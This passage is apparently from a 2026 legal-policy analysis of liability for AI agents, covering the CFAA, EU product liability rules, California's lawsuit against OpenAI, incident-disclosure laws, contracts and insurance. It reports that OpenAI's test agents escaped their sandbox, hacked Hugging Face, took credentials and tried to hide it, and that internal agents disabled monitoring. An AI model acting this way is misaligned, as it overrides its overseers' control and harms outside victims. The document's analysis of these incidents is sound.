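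Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that the law assumes a simple chain in which one company develops a system, another deploys it and a user directs it. When several agents from different companies work together, a claimant may not be able to tell whose choice caused the harm. Srinivasan wants policymakers to require systems that make actions traceable before courts have to improvise. This seems right, and it would make AB 316 more effective in practice, because a claimant who can't show which agent did the damage won't know which defendant to sue.

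AB 316 is mostly a precaution, because the argument that an AI agent caused the harm on its own was already failing. Judges no longer have to hear that argument, and companies' lawyers have less reason to describe an agent as if it were a person acting independently.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. To hold a manufacturer liable, a claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Axios expects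 the directive to make compensation easier to get for people harmed by commercial AI software.

It would not have helped Hugging Face. Only human beings can claim compensation under it, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work at all. The intrusion also happened five months too early for the law to apply, and OpenAI's research model was never on the market.

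Someone whose agent wiped their family photographs could claim under the directive if the data loss cost them money or caused another loss that national law compensates. The claim might still fail if the agent was OpenClaw, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion would not protect a company that built OpenClaw into a paid product. The gym customer's claim would fail because losing a place on a waiting list is neither an injury nor damage to property or data.

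Each EU member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December, so a claimant in Lyon will sue under French legislation and one in Munich under German, rather than under the directive itself. If a country is late, people there may have to wait for the directive's full benefit. Details of court procedure will differ between countries even if they meet the deadline.

The EU planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases in which a claimant must prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for such a law. A hacked company is in one of these gaps because it can't use the product rules and has to rely on the ordinary negligence law of whichever country's rules apply.

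The EU's AI Act doesn't fill that gap, because it mainly sets duties that regulators enforce with fines, which don't go to the victim. Axios reports that enforcement has begun and that companies may be fined for failing to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content. The stricter rules for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, have not yet taken effect. A breach of the Act might help a claimant show carelessness under national law, but most office agents that update customer records are unlikely to count as high-risk.

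### Whether the law needs to change

Scholars disagree about how much of this calls for new law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, examines negligence, product liability and causation, and The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* places Herbosch among those who think AI agents don't require a fundamental change in the law. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the large models on which agents are built. However, Ramakrishnan's article treats tort law mainly as a means of controlling risks of physical injury, which is not the kind of harm a hacked company suffers.

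Others look to agency law, which decides when one person is bound by what another does on their behalf. It was made for human agents who receive authority from an identifiable principal, though the shared word "agent" makes it tempting to apply to AI. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that present agency law lacks adequate tools for AI agents, partly because "shadow principals" also influence what they do. Lee would adapt agency law rather than abandon it. An adapted version could help with the wholesaler's agent, which formally acted for the sales manager but whose behaviour depended on choices by the developer, the supplier and IT.

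*Just Security*, an online law and policy journal, has published two more pessimistic assessments. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called in October for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on 2 December, Rossini (2026) concluded that essential gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers".

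Rossini's conclusion fits the wholesaler's case well. The developer of the wholesaler's model didn't choose the agent's permissions, and the CFAA excludes claims for negligently designed software. The Hugging Face case is different because OpenAI both developed and deployed the model. The gap in that case comes from what the victim has to prove and what kind of loss it suffered, and a law aimed only at developers wouldn't necessarily close it.

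As its defenders argue, existing law makes it easy to find somebody to sue. For example, OpenAI ran the test, and the wholesaler chose the login. But the victim often has no good claim against that defendant. A modest change that would fix much of the problem is to let victims recover the cost of an intrusion from whoever deployed the agent, if that deployer failed to take reasonable precautions. Congress could add this right to the CFAA's civil provision without making carelessness a crime.

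Even then, a judgment would normally be against the company. It would settle who pays, and the evidence might show which executive ignored a warning, but these laws don't require a company to decide beforehand who will have to explain a failure.

### The legal routes compared

| Claimant | Legal route | What they must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prosecutors | CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional unauthorised access that recklessly caused damage | No person intended the agent to enter the victim's computers |
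| A hacked company | CFAA, section 1030(g) | A violation of the Act, and usually at least $5,000 in losses within a year | The same lack of intent, and the exclusion for negligent software design |
| A hacked company | Negligence | A duty of care, a breach, causation and a loss the law compensates | The loss is often purely financial |
| A person whose body or property an agent harmed | Negligence; in California, AB 316 bars the autonomy defence | The same elements | Whether the harm was foreseeable, and whose carelessness caused it |
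| A person whose body or property an agent harmed | Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | That the activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm | Courts are unlikely to put useful AI in that category |
| An individual in the EU | Product Liability Directive, through national law | A defect, damage of a listed kind and the link between them | Purely financial losses don't count, and nor do products sold before the new rules |
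| A hacked company in the EU | National negligence law | Usually fault, causation and loss | The directive covers only natural persons, and the EU dropped its proposed law on fault |

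## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the duty to disclose incidents

In early August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. An attorney general is a state's chief law officer and can sue on the public's behalf. A preservation letter is a warning that a lawsuit may follow, not an accusation, and a court can punish a company that deletes relevant messages after receiving one. The letters were probably the most useful step the states could have taken so quickly, because so much about this incident depends on what OpenAI's staff told one another in May and June.

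California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office names two defendants, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders for people or companies that the state may identify later. Bonta did not name any executive. Florida's attorney general, by contrast, sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over alleged harm to consumers, according to Smalley's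 *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

### Why the state need not prove an intent to hack

A hacked company that sues under the CFAA must show that someone intended the access. If it sues for negligence, it may be unable to recover purely financial losses. Bonta avoided both problems by suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't mean to. A private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice, but the Attorney General doesn't need to find such a person. California can therefore try to prove its case by comparing what OpenAI told the public about its testing with how it tested, and the intentions of the agents or their developers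 hardly matter.

Public nuisance law is much older. It covers conditions that harm a whole community, such as a blocked highway or a polluted river, and lets the state have them removed. The state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), adds that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments.

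California has extended nuisance law before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the first suit. That case helps Bonta because it shows a business can create a nuisance without intending to hurt anyone. But the lead paint was still on the walls when the court ruled, whereas OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs in July.

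Bonta responds that both the testing and the danger are continuing. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's announcement in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even so, a judge may hesitate to treat the risk of a future hack as an interference with a public right. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids, partly because it didn't want nuisance law to displace the rest of the law on products. California courts don't have to follow that ruling, but OpenAI's lawyers will certainly cite it.

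The unfair competition claim looks stronger because it requires only a misleading promise. The suit does not include a negligence claim, although Bonta's own summary describes negligence well. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place."

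### What California alleges and what OpenAI has conceded

| California's allegation | What OpenAI has conceded | What OpenAI has not conceded |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | It turned safeguards off on purpose, and early signals "should have" led to an earlier response | That it could have foreseen an attack on another company |
| OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs | Staff saw signs in May and June, and the company handled them badly | That anyone deliberately ignored them |
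| Its safety promises were deceptive | Its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the breach | That it misled anyone |
| It lost control of agents over 80 times in testing | The number, according to the state | The number is absent from its published reply to the suit |
| It obstructed the investigation | Nothing | It says it has worked constructively with the Attorney General |

The phrase "ignored or missed" is carefully chosen, because OpenAI has come close to admitting that it missed the signs. Ignoring them would be worse, and the evidence on whether it did is mixed. The on-call staff on 27 June didn't ignore their alert, but they let the run continue.

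Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has already conceded the lack of monitoring, so half of the state's deception case is close to proven. The remaining dispute is about what OpenAI promised. OpenAI could argue that its public statements concerned products and not internal research, and the state will need to point to a statement that an ordinary reader would have understood to cover both.

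The figure of 80 is the most striking new fact in the case and the hardest to interpret. Bonta's office says OpenAI supplied it, and the complaint gives it as "over 80" while the press release says "at least 80". Nobody has published a definition of losing control, so the term might cover an agent that opened a website it shouldn't have as well as the intrusion into Hugging Face. Without the number of tests, nobody can turn the figure into a rate or compare it with Anthropic's.

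It is also unclear how many of these incidents the public already knew about. The headline in Mills (2026), *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes all of them as hidden. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public log lists 28, and that the company never disclosed the "vast majority". If all 28 are among the 80, the headline in Mills is an exaggeration, but about two-thirds were still undisclosed, which is serious. Focal News, a little-known local site, also lists schools, small businesses, a law enforcement agency and a federal agency among the unnamed victims. The complaint mentions foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

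The obstruction claim depends partly on what counts as a reasonable time to respond. Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and a large company can legitimately need longer than that to search its files. But the state's description of OpenAI's response suggests more than slowness. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's list of what it received: public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which can't show how OpenAI's own staff made their decisions.

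### OpenAI's defence

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Smalley quotes a longer version of the statement, in which OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organisations.

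Anthropic and Meta both reported that their models had reached real companies during tests. Those incidents don't excuse OpenAI's, which was by far the largest. But if no lab was monitoring its tests properly in early July, OpenAI could make the narrower argument that it was following normal industry practice, though courts don't always accept normal practice as good enough.

A better argument for OpenAI is that the lawsuit may lead other companies to conclude that it is safer to publish less. The complaint's figures of about 700 attacking agents and 17,600 actions match those that investigators had already published, so OpenAI's openness helped the state to sue it. That risk is probably a good reason for a judge to give credit for voluntary disclosure when setting penalties.

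OpenAI's voluntary disclosure isn't a reason to drop the case. A company that discloses voluntarily can stop when the questions become awkward. OpenAI chose what to publish, and the independent investigators did not check its account of its own decisions.

### What the state wants from the court

California wants an injunction, a court order that would change how OpenAI develops and tests its models, and an order to abate the alleged nuisance. Smalley says the state also wants money restored to the individuals and organisations that lost it, while Boone describes a request that OpenAI surrender profits from the risky practices. OpenAI could have to surrender profits even if nobody can be found to repay, but it may be hard to determine what it gained from testing an unreleased model.

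The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and everything depends on what a court counts as a violation:

| If the court counts | Violations | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each recorded action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |

These totals assume that the court imposes the full penalty and holds both defendants responsible for every violation. A court could also count violations by the number of misleading statements, or by the number of people who saw them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 deceptive communications at $1,250 each. The lowest penalty in the range would be less than many companies spend on lawyers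 in such a case.

The injunction would therefore probably matter more. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said its stronger testing standards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company under pressure to release models is constantly tempted to relax precautions like these, and a court order would prevent it from doing so quietly. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. A voluntary pause can thus be as short as six days, though the dates alone don't show whether the company had fixed anything in that time.

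The order would be difficult to draft. A judge can't just require "adequate" monitoring of OpenAI's agents, because the industry has no agreed standard. Johnson notes METR's testimony to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. The order could instead require things a court can check, such as a named person with authority to stop a run and a report to the state whenever an agent leaves its sandbox.

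Little has happened since the filing. According to Mills, OpenAI announced on the day of the suit that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. OpenAI may have planned this earlier, and the arrangement might not cover internal research, during which the breach happened. Bonta repeated in his newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court ruling had been reported by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal response wasn't due until at least mid-December.

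### Whether any law required OpenAI to disclose the incident

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has argued that no policy would have required the company to disclose the incident. If she is right, the public knows about it because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI chose to admit its part. However, three sets of rules may have required disclosure.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
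|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Injury or death from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an appropriate authority such as the police |
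| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Closely similar to California's | 72 hours | A state office that oversees AI developers |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

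SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and cost far less. Of the law's reporting triggers, only the one about deception comes close to applying. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so that exclusion probably doesn't apply. Agents used an improvised message board and obtained credentials for OpenAI's security tool, and Focal News reports that they tried to conceal their activity. The state would still have to show that this conduct deceived OpenAI and revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Careful lawyers could reasonably have disagreed about whether OpenAI should report it.

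The agents that disabled monitoring, which OpenAI reported in October, fit this trigger better, because deceiving the developer's monitors is much closer to what legislators had in mind than breaking into another company is.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges this kind of failure over monitoring, but the first page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. He may have left out SB 53 because he doubted that OpenAI's framework clearly covered these tests. He could still use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

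In February, before these events, a watchdog called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released another model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor, since a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its own choosing and be honest about it. His description of the law also explains why a serious incident can fall outside it.

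New York's law did not yet apply in July 2026. The version legislators first passed in 2025 was broader, covering a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that description well. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, so a similar incident in 2027 might not be covered either.

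The European rules are the most serious problem for Toner's argument. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, treats a cyberattack involving a model as a possible serious breach and gives the developer five days to report it after learning of the model's involvement. OpenAI learned of it on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. But the AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, and the research model did most of the damage. The case for a duty therefore depends on GPT-5.6 Sol and whether OpenAI had already put it on the European market. Even if the duty applied, the Commission could not fine developers of such models until 2 August.

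Toner's claim is therefore slightly too broad if "disclosure" includes a confidential report to a regulator, but it holds up well if disclosure means telling the public. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and none of the three sets of rules required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. Data-breach laws wouldn't have helped much either, because they mostly require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, and here that organisation was the victim.

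These rules also leave out nearly everyone who deploys an agent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models, and the European code applies to providers of general-purpose models. The wholesaler doesn't have to tell an AI regulator when its agent changes a customer's bank details, and Andrew Bird didn't have to tell one when his agent removed a stranger from a waiting list.

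A rule covering these cases would be fairly easy to write. It could require deployers to notify a system's owner within 72 hours of discovering that their agent entered or altered the system without permission. OpenAI would have met that deadline, since it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. But a deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for intrusions. Anthropic took three months to find its April intrusion, and a duty to notify would have had no effect until then. The rule would also need to require deployers to monitor their agents, which would be harder to enforce against a wholesaler than against OpenAI.

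### Which rulings would settle something

California makes its allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it believes them based on what it has learned but hasn't yet proved them. Some of its wording is open to challenge. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it became aware of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face. That may be true of the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's report shows that responders knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service.

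The allegation about the 80 incidents deserves the most weight because the state says OpenAI admitted it, and OpenAI could easily deny that if it were false. The claim about a culture of "growth and rapid model development" deserves less weight, since almost any fast-growing company could face it.

OpenAI will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the case. In deciding that motion, the judge would assume that the allegations are true and consider only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. If California defeats the motion, the ruling would show that nuisance or unfair competition law can apply to AI testing, but newspapers may well report it as a finding that OpenAI did something wrong. If the nuisance claim fails, other states will have less reason to copy it, and the case could continue on the promises alone.

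An order to hand over internal documents could do more for accountability than a penalty. The state could use the documents to resolve questions that OpenAI's report left open about 27 June and the July restart, and then to name some of the defendants it has sued as "Does". OpenAI may object that the documents are confidential or would help attackers, but a judge could let the state see them without making them public.

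If the case goes to trial, a judge would probably make the findings on foreseeability and deception without a jury. Those findings would bind OpenAI, but only a published appellate decision would set a precedent for other companies in California. That can take a long time, as it did in the lead paint case.

The two sides may settle long before then. Companies usually settle without admitting wrongdoing, so a settlement could leave every disputed fact in the table unresolved. It could still be useful if Bonta insisted on publishing the list of incidents and the job titles of the people who can stop a run.

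## Contracts, insurance and official guidance

California's case may take years to decide who is accountable for one intrusion. Companies that deploy agents can settle part of that question beforehand by agreeing with suppliers and insurers on who will bear a loss, and by assigning specific duties to specific people. The wholesaler had a contract for its connector, but nobody had read the clause about losses.

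### How cloud companies divide responsibility

Cloud providers rent out computers and storage under a "shared responsibility" model. The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that isolates customers from each other, while the customer secures what it stores and runs there. The provider is at fault if a burglar steals a disk from the data centre, but the customer is at fault if it leaves its payroll files open to the internet.

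Many early customers mistakenly believed that storing data with Amazon Web Services made Amazon responsible for protecting it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analysis by Dave Vellante and Krista Case. Vellante and Case argue that AI agents need a different model, because the cloud divided responsibility by layer, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. Their "shared accountability" model would set out what each party may do, which of them can halt an agent, who must supply the evidence afterwards and who bears the cost.

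Dividing responsibility by layer works when a failure clearly belongs to one layer, but in the wholesaler's fraud, fixing the model, the connector or the login alone would have prevented the loss. Each party can therefore truthfully say that another could have stopped it.

The boundary of responsibility can also move after the contract is signed. If a developer updates the model behind a service, the agent may behave differently even though the deployer changed nothing. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital development agency, IMDA, recommends that deployers treat a model update as a reason to review the agent again.

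One of the framework's company case studies shows a way to restore a clear boundary. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, confines agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own product by default. If such an agent corrupts records, MSD knows which supplier to call. But a confined agent can't do jobs that span several systems, which are often the ones a company most wants to automate.

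### What model developers promise their customers

Three kinds of contract clause matter most when an agent causes a loss. A warranty is a promise about what the product will do. A liability cap limits what the supplier must pay if something goes wrong. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against the other party.

In their standard 2025 terms for business customers, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic warranted that a model's output would be accurate, and both left customers to check whether it suited their purpose. Both companies generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They also promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed copyright or other intellectual property, but that promise would not cover a claim that an agent had wiped a stranger's records. Suppliers revise these terms often,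 and large customers can negotiate their own.

A cap based on fees has little to do with the harm an agent can cause. If the wholesaler paid £40 a month for its model, a cap of 12 months' fees would be £480, compared with the £6,000 it lost. A firm whose agent handles a few invoices a week would pay less and so have a lower cap, even if the agent could empty the company's bank account.

There is a reasonable case for caps, because a developer that sells access for a few pounds can't inspect every customer's database, and the customer decides what the agent may open. Without a cap, the developer would have to charge careful customers for the risks that careless ones take. But the cap normally also applies when the developer is at fault, for instance because an update made the model easier to fool. Courts in some places refuse to enforce a cap in cases of fraud or gross negligence, which the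 customer would have to prove.

IMDA advises deployers to divide obligations clearly in their contracts, particularly on security, performance and data protection. Deployers should also ask suppliers to disclose what an agent can do and how it handles data, and to provide a separate identity for each agent and a log of the tools it calls. If a supplier refuses, the deployer should look for an alternative or give the agent less access. A small business cannot renegotiate OpenAI's terms but can decide what its own agent may open, so limiting access is its most realistic option.

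Usually, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The customer who lost a place in the pilates class had no agreement with the developer of Andrew Bird's agent. Hugging Face is in a better position than most victims because OpenAI was its customer. A claim for breach of contract can cover purely financial losses, and the claimant normally doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness, so it avoids the main obstacles under the CFAA and negligence law. Hugging Face's claim would still depend on whether its agreement with OpenAI covered what OpenAI's agents did through other people's accounts, and whether that agreement had its own liability cap.

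### What insurance policies cover

An insurer can take on losses that a supplier won't. Three common kinds of policy might apply to losses an agent causes, though insurers wrote most of them with human employees and thieves in mind.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Investigating a breach, restoring data, income lost during an outage, and claims from people whose data leaked | Cover often depends on unauthorised access, and the agent may have had permission |
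| Professional liability | Claims that the company did its work for a client badly | It responds to clients' claims, not to the company's own losses |
| Crime | Stolen money, including some payments that a thief tricks an employee into making | The thief may have tricked an agent, which is not an employee |

Cyber cover for break-ins or unauthorized actions is a poor fit for the case in which an agent deleted a database in nine seconds, because nobody broke in and the agent had permission to delete. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, which would fit that case much better, but a company has to check that it bought this cover.

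The wholesaler would probably try its crime policy first. Its insurer could argue that the thief had deceived only software. The wholesaler could reply that a clerk sent the refund because of a false record, so the thief had deceived an employee indirectly. Both arguments are reasonable. Many insurers also pay less for this kind of fraud than for ordinary theft, and some refuse to pay if, as in this case, nobody phoned to check the new bank details.

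According to InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, insurers regard AI-assisted attacks as events that could trigger cover for response costs, data recovery and lost business, but companies are still clarifying how their existing policies apply. An outsider's attack resembles the hacking that cyber policies already cover, so it is an easier case than a mistake by the policyholder's own agent.

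### AI exclusions and AI-specific cover

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover losses that AI causes. The insurance industry calls this "silent" cover, and neither the insurer nor the policyholder can be sure of it until there is a claim. The drug company Merck faced similar uncertainty after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when it claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Several insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war and the US government had blamed Russia's military for the attack. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023.

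Some insurers are now adding explicit exclusions for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

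An exclusion that broad could leave a company with very little cover, because so much ordinary office software now includes some AI. It could also discourage companies from keeping good records, because an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. The wholesaler's log showed only that the sales manager had changed the bank details, and records that poor could make a claim harder to refuse. Policyholders still have to cooperate with the insurer's investigation and can't honestly hide the agent's part.

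Other insurers instead sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at the Lloyd's market in London, that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, launched the same year, planning to combine insurance with a security standard for agents and audits against that standard. These products are much clearer than silent cover, but they are new and few claims have tested them.

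Insurance could also help security controls catch up with the adoption of AI agents. An insurer can charge less if each agent has its own login, or refuse cover if not. Cyber insurers did something similar with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber policy because the company had allegedly overstated its use of multi-factor authentication in its application. Such applications also help with accountability, because someone at the company has to sign them.

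Insurers need to know which controls reduce losses, but they have little history of agents' failures. They also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once. If one faulty model update cost 10,000 policyholders $100,000 each, the total would be $1 billion. The risk of such simultaneous losses explains broad exclusions better than any belief that a typical office agent is dangerous.

### A $2 million loss

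Suppose a company pays a supplier $10,000 a month for an agent, and the agent causes a $2 million loss. The contract caps the supplier's liability at 12 months' fees, or $120,000. The company's insurer pays up to $1 million after the company bears the first $100,000 as a deductible.

| What happens | Supplier pays | Insurer pays | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay in full | $120,000 | $1,000,000 | $880,000 |
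| The supplier successfully denies liability | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| An AI exclusion applies | $120,000 | $0 | $1,880,000 |
| Neither pays | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |

The exclusion costs the deployer $1 million, more than eight times the maximum it could recover from the supplier. A company with limited time to read documents should therefore probably read its insurance policy first.

The deductible doesn't add to the $880,000, because the loss is far above the policy's limit. If the loss is *L* and the supplier pays its $120,000, the insurer pays the smaller of $1 million and *L* − $220,000. The insurer reaches its limit when *L* is $1.22 million, and the deployer bears every dollar above that. If the loss doubled to $4 million, the deployer's share would more than triple, to $2.88 million.

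Even the first row could understate the deployer's loss. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually try to recover its money from whoever caused the loss, and InternetUA notes that this may include negligent third parties. The insurer normally has no better rights than its customer had, so the $120,000 cap would limit its claim too. If the policy gave the insurer first claim to that $120,000, the deployer would be left with a $1 million loss, not $880,000.

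The example also assumes that the loss falls on the deployer. If the agent harms a stranger, a liability policy normally pays only when the deployer is liable, and the law often makes that hard to prove. The stranger might then have to claim on their own insurance or bear the loss.

### Whether model developers should share the cost of attacks

In early December 2026, business leaders at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York disagreed about who should pay when criminals use AI to attack companies. According to CFi.CN's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026), a Chinese report on the event, AI-assisted hackers had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies within weeks.

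InternetUA reported that cybersecurity researchers had documented one attacker who used commercially available models to do this, at an estimated cost of a few tens of dollars per successful break-in. Neither outlet names the researchers, so readers can't check how they estimated the cost or whether it includes failed attempts. The general point about cost doesn't depend on the exact figure. At $30 each, 100 break-ins would cost the attacker $3,000, while the victims would spend $2 million in total if each spent $20,000 on its investigation.

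Kraft Heinz's chief executive thought the creators of AI models should bear more responsibility and that technology companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves, but he was unsure who should ultimately pay. The chief executive of UPS put more of the burden on businesses like her own. UPS holds 70 petabytes of data, she said, and has to answer for it if something goes wrong. She wanted AI companies and their customers to agree on how to share security costs, but thought the solution would depend on the case. She also warned that taking seven days to fix a vulnerability, once acceptable, was now far too slow.

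Google's representative likened the question to whether computer makers are liable for crimes that people commit with their machines. Google's head of infrastructure also stressed that AI benefits defenders because it can find and repair flaws faster and help prove mathematically that software is safe.

The comparison with computer makers is partly fair. Nobody expects a laptop manufacturer to compensate fraud victims, and a general-purpose model has far more lawful uses than criminal ones. But a manufacturer loses contact with a laptop after selling it, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and can refuse it or close the account. The comparison works much better for open-weight models, which criminals can run on their own computers.

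Existing contracts can't divide these costs, because the victim has no contract with the developer whose model the criminal used. The criminal has broken a contract with the developer, but that doesn't help the victim. Sharing the cost would take a new law or a common fund. There is a precedent in the US nuclear industry, where reactor operators must buy private insurance and all contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. A similar AI fund could pay a victim who never learns which model the attacker used. However, careful developers would subsidise careless ones unless contributions depended on each company's record.

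At the conference, the UN Secretary-General and Portugal's foreign minister called for AI to be regulated as strictly as toys, aviation and shipping. Regulation might prevent some attacks, but it doesn't settle who pays for the damage from others. For now, InternetUA concludes, a business can't count on compensation from a developer just because an attacker used the developer's model. UPS's position is therefore the safest for a company to base its plans on, even if Kraft Heinz's is fairer.

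### What official guidance asks deployers to do

Governments have given companies much more advice about the companies' own AI agents than about other people's. Three official texts from 2026 cover similar topics. CISA announced the joint guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners on 1 May. Singapore launched its framework in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

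The US text is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper NIST published in February, consists mostly of questions for the public. NIST plans to build working examples from commercial products and publish a practical guide.

| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Booth and colleagues (NIST) | IMDA (Singapore) |
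|---|---|---|---|
| Human owner | Define risk ownership and legal accountability in company policy | Ask how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation | Tie each agent to a supervising agent, a human user or a department |
| Agent identity | A distinct identity for each agent; refuse access to unregistered agents | Ask what information the identity should contain | A unique identity, issued and tracked centrally |
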